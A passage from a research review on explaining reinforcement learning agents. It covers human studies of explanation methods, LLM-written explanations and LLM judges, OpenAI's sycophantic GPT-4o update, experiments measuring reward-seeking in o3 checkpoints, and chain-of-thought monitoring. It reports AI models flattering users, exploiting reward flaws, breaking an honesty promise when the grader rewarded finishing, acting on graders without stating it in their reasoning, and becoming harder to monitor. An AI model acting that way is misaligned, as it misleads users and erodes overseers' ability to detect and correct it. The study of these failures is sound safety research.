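Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so people without an explanation had learned very little. The causal explanations raised the number of correct predictions from about 4.2 to 5.5 out of 8, a statistically significant difference. They also had a smaller but significant advantage over explanations that only named relevant variables. The detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation.

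People's trust in the agent and their ratings of their own understanding hardly differed between the conditions. They improved here without feeling that they understood more, whereas people in the Ms. Pacman study overestimated their understanding, so self-ratings can err in either direction.

It is less clear whether participants learned about the agent or about the game. The explanations follow a hand-drawn graph of how the game works, so an agent would get much the same justification for building supply depots whether its reason was good or bad. Madumal and colleagues did test whether their learned model could predict the agent's actions. Its accuracy reached 94.7 percent in StarCraft II, but was only about 57 percent in a walking task with continuous actions.

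The method in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) does not need a hand-drawn graph. It trains a separate network alongside the agent for each source of reward, to estimate how strongly that source affects each situation. To explain a choice, the program compares the route the agent took with the route the user expected. A typical explanation is that the lower route passes close to dangerous blue objects, so the upper one seems safer.

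One study tested explanations with 81 people and an agent crossing a small room. Participants predicted three times whether the agent would go up or down. The first prediction was always wrong, because the researchers decided which objects were dangerous only after the participant had answered. The other two predictions measured what participants had learned from the explanation.

| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
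|---|---|
| Experiential | 86% |
| Average forecast return of each route | 67% |
| Heat map of forecast returns | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The percentages imply groups of about 20, so the lead over the forecast returns was a difference of four people. Only the experiential explanations named the dangerous objects, which was the information participants needed. Some of the benefit may therefore come from naming the objects in words, regardless of the method used to identify them. Giving another group only a note that the agent avoids blue could have tested this.

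Together with the Ms. Pacman results, this gives only modest support to the idea that seeing an agent's forecasts helps people predict what the agent will do. Forecasts may help more when a program first turns them into statements about objects and events.

### Finding a fault by asking for examples

In these studies, a program chose most of what people saw. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead lets users search recordings of an agent for clips that match a query. In a highway simulation, a user can use menus to request clips in which the agent starts in the top lane behind another car and ends in the bottom lane. The tool translates the request into a logical formula and returns up to four matching clips at a time.

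The study compared it with HIGHLIGHTS, which summarizes an agent's behavior with clips of important states. The version in this study also chose clips that differed from one another. Users could move forward and back through the 40 clips but couldn't ask for particular ones.

The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT and five used HIGHLIGHTS. The agent drove normally until it was in the second lane with another car below it on the screen. A second policy then took over and tried to crash into other cars. After watching two clips of the fault, participants suggested possible triggers and used their tool to check them. An exact answer earned 3 points and a partial answer earned 1.

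Four of the eight ASQ-IT users found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. The average final score was 1.88 for ASQ-IT users and 1.4 for HIGHLIGHTS users. If the two tools were equally good, a score difference at least this large in ASQ-IT's favor would occur about a third of the time, so the scores are weak evidence that ASQ-IT is better.

How people worked is more informative. The HIGHLIGHTS users began with better ideas. Four listed the correct trigger after the first two clips, but three later rejected it for a broader, only partly correct answer. They complained that they couldn't find the clips they needed to check their ideas, and that the tool tended to show moments close to a crash without the events that led up to it. ASQ-IT users could ask for clips with and without the suspected trigger. Six revised their first ideas, and four of those improved their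 scores.

This kind of search is a limited version of an experiment. It finds situations in which the suspected cause is present or absent, but these may also differ in other ways, and it can't show situations the agent never entered. The test also suited the tool, because users could describe the trigger exactly using its menus. A real fault might depend on something the designers hadn't included, such as speed, which users in an earlier trial had asked for. Amitai ran every interview in person, which may have influenced the participants.

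### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn technical results into readable text and answer follow-up questions. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use five cooperating language-model agents to choose a suitable explanation method for a user's question, run it and describe the result. They report that the system usually matches questions to the right method. A good answer requires the right method, but this finding doesn't show that the answers improve anyone's understanding.

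*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tests whether explanations written by language models are correct. The models received the state, the agent's action, the rules of the task and how much each feature influenced the decision. Experts scored the explanations from 0 to 2 for soundness, which required correct reasoning about the task, and for fidelity, which required mentioning the most influential features. In LunarLander, GPT-4o's first attempts averaged 1.05 for soundness. When it repeatedly criticized and revised its drafts, the score rose to 1.84. Two models trained to reason step by step scored close to 2 without such revision.

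The fidelity score does not measure whether the list of influential features is correct, so a language model could get a perfect score by accurately describing a misleading list. Xiong and colleagues found large differences between methods for producing these lists in the same task.

Expert scoring is slow, so Belouadah and colleagues also had three language models score the explanations by majority vote. The models matched the experts' soundness scores 76.3 percent of the time. But the experts had given full marks to 148 of the 198 explanations, so giving every explanation full marks would have matched them 74.7 percent of the time. Of the 38 explanations the experts scored as unsound, the models rated only about two-thirds as unsound and gave full marks to seven. They matched the experts on one of the 12 borderline cases.

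When the researchers added more explanations with deliberate mistakes, the judges recognized 80 percent of the unsound ones. In borderline cases, the judges tended to accept a fluent explanation that contained a few correct points, even if the rest was vague, and sometimes rejected correct explanations over a difference in wording. Newer models would probably catch more mistakes, but even a judge that caught every mistake would not show whether an explanation helps a person.

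*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares how much explanations help people with how much they help model judges. The 28 human participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's own explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. With about 700 predictions in each phase, such a small gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance or practice.

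Explanations raised the prediction accuracy of language-model judges by about 31 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. These averages cover explanations from three models and a larger set of questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the human results. On the questions that people also answered, the judges agreed with them only about 60 percent of the time, even though there were just two possible answers. A researcher who relied on model judges could conclude that explanations help people a great deal when the benefit is close to zero.

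Researchers can use language models without relying on the models' opinions. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) extracts rules from a written explanation and tests whether they are correct, much as Kim, Mun and colleagues tested predictions by running the agent in Crafter. *From Actions to Words* (2025) asks people to match written summaries to videos of a goal-directed agent, a short-sighted one and one that acts at random. Either test can show that a well-written summary doesn't fit the agent, and the matching task also tests whether people can use the summary.

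### Convincing explanations and correct ones

People judge an explanation partly by whether it makes sense to them, but a false explanation can also make sense. One of Hong and Roth's participants predicted GPT-4's answer correctly, then switched to a wrong prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant had inferred from the explanation that GPT-4 would also call police officers' work dangerous. The comparison was plausible but didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

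An explanation can also be correct but useless. In the room-crossing study, one group learned that the agent's average forecast return was 9.85 for going up and 9.69 for going down. These numbers accurately explain the choice in one sense, but they don't help anyone predict what the agent will do when the objects move. The sentence describing Ms. Pacman's next action was also true, but people who read it identified the goal little better than chance.

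An explanation can be useful even if it is partly wrong. The combined reward networks behind the experiential explanations predicted the agent's action in 72 percent of cases, and in 83 percent when at least one network gave a strong signal. That was accurate enough for people to predict two simple choices. Saying that one route "feels safer" also helps people predict the agent, although it doesn't show that the agent feels anything.

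Researchers need to test the same explanations for both fidelity and usefulness, because an explanation that improves people's predictions isn't necessarily true, nor is a high-fidelity one necessarily useful. They also need to judge people's answers against a correct answer that doesn't come from the method being tested. Deshmukh and colleagues instead counted people as wrong when they disagreed with the method.

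### From game players to engineers

Most participants in these studies were members of the public who watched or predicted a game for a few minutes. Amitai and colleagues note that paid online participants have an incentive to finish quickly, so they recruited students for the fault-finding task. Towers and colleagues say they should have added attention checks and more questions, and some of their participants reported being confused by the task.

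Engineers might do better than study participants with some explanations. Someone who works with rewards every day could probably distinguish a steady 0.5 per step from an occasional 1, so the Ms. Pacman study may underestimate the value of forecasts to professionals. But engineers also have a harder task, because participants chose from four goals or two directions, while an engineer with a failing agent has no list of possible causes and may be looking for several faults at once. People can also interpret a familiar game's agent through a familiar story, such as wanting to survive, but there may be no such story for an industrial controller.

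Knowing a game well doesn't by itself make someone a good substitute for an engineer. In Madumal and colleagues' study, StarCraft II experience did not correlate significantly with prediction scores. In *CausalXRL* (2026), Zhang, Mueller and Papenhausen asked eight strategy-game players, each with more than seven years' experience, to rate their understanding of an agent and their trust in it. Such players can notice when an explanation misrepresents the strategy, but their ratings don't show whether an engineer could use the explanation to repair the agent.

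Engineers can also read the reward code, search the logs and rerun the agent, so a fair control group should have those tools too. In Xiong and colleagues' work, an explanation led engineers to the bug in the game bots, but this was a single success without a control group. The engineers might have found the bug just as quickly by checking the logs.

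## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement

Many of the comparisons described so far took dozens of training runs, but developers of large language models can rarely afford to repeat even one. When such a model turns out to flatter its users, its developer has to look for the cause in the history of a single run, in copies of the model saved during training, or in the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

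### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, and gives its account of what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

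During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each response, and their relative weights shape the final behavior. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

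A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. With 80 percent of the weight on the main signal and the rest on user ratings, the frank answer scores 0.90 and the flattering one 0.66. If the main signal's weight falls to 40 percent, the frank answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.78, so training starts to reinforce flattery.

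OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The previous version gave more balanced answers, so something in the update was responsible. To show that it was the ratings, OpenAI would have had to train a version with every change except the ratings (an ablation). Its account includes no ablation and no measurements of how sycophantic the two versions were. OpenAI often tested small changes separately before combining them, but separate tests can't reveal an effect that only the combination produces. Testing every combination of even the three changes it named would mean comparing eight versions.

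OpenAI was more cautious about memory, saying that it had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that there was no evidence that it did so broadly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account is more specific about the signals but adds no experiment.

It is more informative about why nobody stopped the release. OpenAI's standard tests of behavior generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model based on the favorable results and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was also a weak check for sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that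 had learned to please raters would be likely to do well on those.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments designed to produce similar failures. Language models trained in four controlled environments with loopholes in the reward or the evaluation learned shortcuts, such as overstating their confidence that an answer was correct. In some cases, the normal performance score stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common. Because the researchers knew the loopholes in advance, the link between reward and trait is clearer than in GPT-4o's case, but the experiments don't show how often released models acquire traits this way.

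OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to the thumbs-up signal as a whole rather than to particular ratings, which fits Blank and colleagues' finding that sycophancy came from examples spread across all the preference data. Each thumbs-up might be a reasonable reaction to one pleasant answer, and the problem would come from what millions of them have in common. If so, changing the weight of the whole signal would be a better remedy than deleting the worst examples, and a better test of the explanation.

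### Comparing saved copies of o3

A developer usually saves copies of a model during training, and testing them takes much less compute than training again. In a post about o3 and newer models, OpenAI reports that during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, the models reasoned more and more about how a scenario was scored or overseen. They did so in games as well as in tests of capability and alignment. But a model can mention its grader without changing what it does.

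In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the grader, the automated process that scores responses, affects a model's actions. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it has learned about which responses the grader rewards. In ordinary training, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. CoinRun agents presented the same problem when the coin was always at the far right.

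To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues gave the model false information. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, set in a fictional world. In one version of this world, the grader prefers list comprehensions, which build a list in a single line of Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other version reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each version, gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each wrote comprehensions.

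If $R$ is the rate of a feature $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the opposing authority, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The subscripts show which style each of them prefers, and $\neg f$ means the alternative to $f$. If a model writes comprehensions 70 percent of the time when the grader prefers them and 30 percent when the users prefer them, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. A model that always writes comprehensions has a gap of zero. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues subtract the log-odds of the rates instead, because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

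The documents include an opposing preference because a simpler design failed. When they covered only one authority, the model tended to infer that the others agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Putting the two authorities in conflict makes it possible to distinguish following the grader from serving the user.

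The documents also never describe how AI models respond to these preferences, so the copies had no such behavior to imitate. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may treat such a prompt as a test. In one transcript they selected, GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the gaps consistently favored the authority each version had learned to please. The method therefore doesn't always point to the grader, although a preference trained in on purpose is probably stronger than one that arises by accident.

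They then applied it to copies of o3 from one run that had no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow from early to late copies, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. If later copies had simply become more responsive to any preference described in the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

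In another test, with higher stakes than coding style, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Copy of o3 | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
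| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy broke the promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the 87 percent does not mean that the documents taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior. In the early copy, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two conditions is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

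### What one training run can show

Besides having had more reinforcement, the late copy is more capable than the early one, has been trained on more tasks, and may have a more accurate representation of graders. It might therefore connect documents about graders to its own situation more readily, even if training had not strengthened any tendency to obey graders. The flat results for the other authorities are evidence against a general improvement in using the documents, but not against one specific to graders. The late copy would still be more reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues' definition, but for a different reason.

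The error bars don't settle this either, because they show how much the answers vary, not how much the gap would change if someone repeated the fine-tuning or trained another o3 from the start. The gap on each evaluation is based on about 1,800 samples, roughly 300 from each fine-tuning run, which works out to one fine-tuned copy for each of three coding features in each direction.

Separate training runs can produce very different models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times, starting from the same weights and using the same prompts in the same order. Half the runs used one wording of the self-scoring question, and half used another. Some models claimed to have feelings, one wrote like a party loyalist, and another praised its own drafts as deserving full marks. Zhong let the model set its own reward, which constrains the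 outcome less than usual, so o3 would probably vary less. But the experiment shows why a trait seen in one run may not be typical of the training method.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It applied the same method but did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ, so this doesn't contradict the o3 finding, but it counts against the idea that any reinforcement of this kind makes a model follow its grader.

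Højmark and colleagues have better evidence about one cause. They compared the ordinary gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 points in the ordinary model and 86 in the other. Because the two versions started from the same model and differed in a known kind of training, the comparison supports the claim that practice at cheating strengthens reward-seeking more generally.

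A developer could come closer to knowing what caused the rise in o3 without repeating the whole run. They could restart training several times from the early copy, with and without a suspect group of tasks. This would show whether those tasks produced the rise and how much it varies by chance.

### Why a trait becomes more common

Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking grows because working out what the grader rewards is useful in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, tries to make such arguments quantitative. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it in experiments with different training pipelines and models.

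More varied training could make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose training reinforces successful behavior 1,000 times, spread evenly across environments. With 10 environments, training reinforces a trick that works in only one of them up to 100 times. With 1,000 environments, it reinforces that trick at most once. A habit of working out what the grader wants could succeed in every environment and be reinforced all 1,000 times, however many environments there are.

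*Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis and explores it in a toy mathematical model. In the model, reasoning about reward becomes dominant by the end of training if the training is varied enough, even when that reasoning is rare at the start. The boundary between becoming dominant and not is roughly a straight line when initial frequency and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold drop in initial frequency therefore requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor. The model shows that the argument is consistent, but testing it on real language models would require runs that use the same computing power and differ only in the number of environments.

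In the CoinRun experiments, varying the coin's position in a few levels was an effective remedy because going right stopped earning the reward in those levels. Following the grader, however, earns reward in every environment by definition. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that adding more environments may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader never gets a lower score for doing so.

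Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact formula for how much a trait changes in one update. It turns out to be the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and $T$ is the average of $s$ over the model's responses. The weight $\omega$ is the probability of a response after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if the update tends to favor responses that show the trait. The last term accounts for any change in the score of the same response between the two models. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, because a sycophantic answer is equally sycophantic whether the model wrote it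 before or after the update. If the trait is measured inside the network, the score can change with the weights, so Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers above the one they measured.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions that come with a hint. It follows the hint in 40 answers, 30 of them correct, and ignores it in 60, 20 of them correct. An update then makes each correct answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong one 0.8 times as likely. The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 40 to 44 percent, because 30 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 44. This rise of 0.04 equals the covariance between following the hint and the factor by which the update multiplies an answer's probability. If half the answers in each group had been correct, the share would have stayed at 40 percent. A reward that depends only on correctness can therefore make following hints more common when answers that follow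 them are correct more often.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion weights. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic with GRPO-style updates and rewarded only correct answers. Except in a control condition, each question came with a suggested answer. The suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition. Each condition had three seeds, and runs with the same seed used the same underlying problems in every condition.

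The sycophancy test used 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score is how often the model picks a wrong answer when the hint suggests it, minus how often it picks the same answer when the hint suggests something else. A model that chooses D 70 percent of the time when the hint suggests D, and 10 percent of the time when the hint suggests B, scores 60 points. The subtraction removes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

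Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change. This match confirms that the researchers can estimate the terms from samples, but it isn't evidence of what caused the update, because the formula follows from the definitions and holds whatever the cause. The causal evidence comes from changing the accuracy of the hints while keeping the problems and the reward the same.

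Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhikers" for traits that spread without being a target of the reward. They compare these traits to the long tails of male widowbirds, which attract mates but don't help the birds survive. Hint-following was less passive than the term suggests, because it helped the model earn its reward during training. With four options, copying a hint that is right half the time earns more than guessing. The trait failed only when the hints became unreliable.

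The result also bears on GPT-4o. Rewarding only correct answers can make a model more sycophantic if agreeing with the user tends to be correct. The timing suggests that the user-rating signal added just before GPT-4o became sycophantic contributed to the change, but other rewards could have contributed too. Following hints in arithmetic is also much narrower than the flattery ChatGPT's users saw, so the experiment shows one way sycophancy can arise but doesn't establish what happened in that update.

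### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Reading these steps is the easiest way to investigate why a model did something. For example, when the late copy of o3 broke its promise, the choice was often explicit in its chain of thought.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had another language model read the reasoning of models such as o3-mini in coding tasks. This could reveal reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the reward, far better than reading actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o worked as the reader even though it was the weaker model. OpenAI's post *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also reports that reading the reasoning worked far better than watching actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning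 was easier to monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind that post, warn that this advantage may not survive changes in training or further scaling.

These studies show that written reasoning helps people catch misbehavior, which is a lower standard than explaining it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes three properties of reasoning. It is legible if a person can follow it, has good coverage if it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer, and is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. Suppose a model picks answer D because a user suggested it, but writes a calculation that arrives at D. A reader could follow every line, find nothing missing, and still get the wrong explanation. Changing the suggestion would expose the problem if the answer changed with it and the reasoning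 never mentioned the suggestion.

A model can also act to influence its grader without mentioning the grader in its reasoning. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two copies of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. In at least 7 percent of transcripts, therefore, the models took such actions without openly reasoning about the grader.

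Anthropic found similar gaps by examining its models' activations, in tests summarized by Højmark and colleagues. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor its reasoning had mentioned. Claude Fable 5's internal representations distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward, which is stronger evidence than a probe alone provides.

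Training can make written reasoning less faithful in several ways. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that models' reasoning may become harder to read as reinforcement moves them further from human-written text. Rewarding the reasoning directly may improve how it looks without making it more accurate, although it might also teach safer reasoning. Rewarding only the final answer still puts some pressure on the reasoning, because the same weights help produce both. Developers who repeatedly use the reasoning to find and fix flaws in training may also inadvertently favor models whose reasoning doesn't reveal such flaws.

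*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the documentation for OpenAI's Astra, reports that reading the chain of thought is a substantially less effective way to monitor Astra than the earlier Sol. Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning, and it has more control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability and rules out changes in architecture and direct pressure on the reasoning. The commentary objects that OpenAI did not consider the pretraining text, which may now include many descriptions of laboratories monitoring their models. Capability and pretraining data both changed between the two models, so comparing them can't show which caused the decline.
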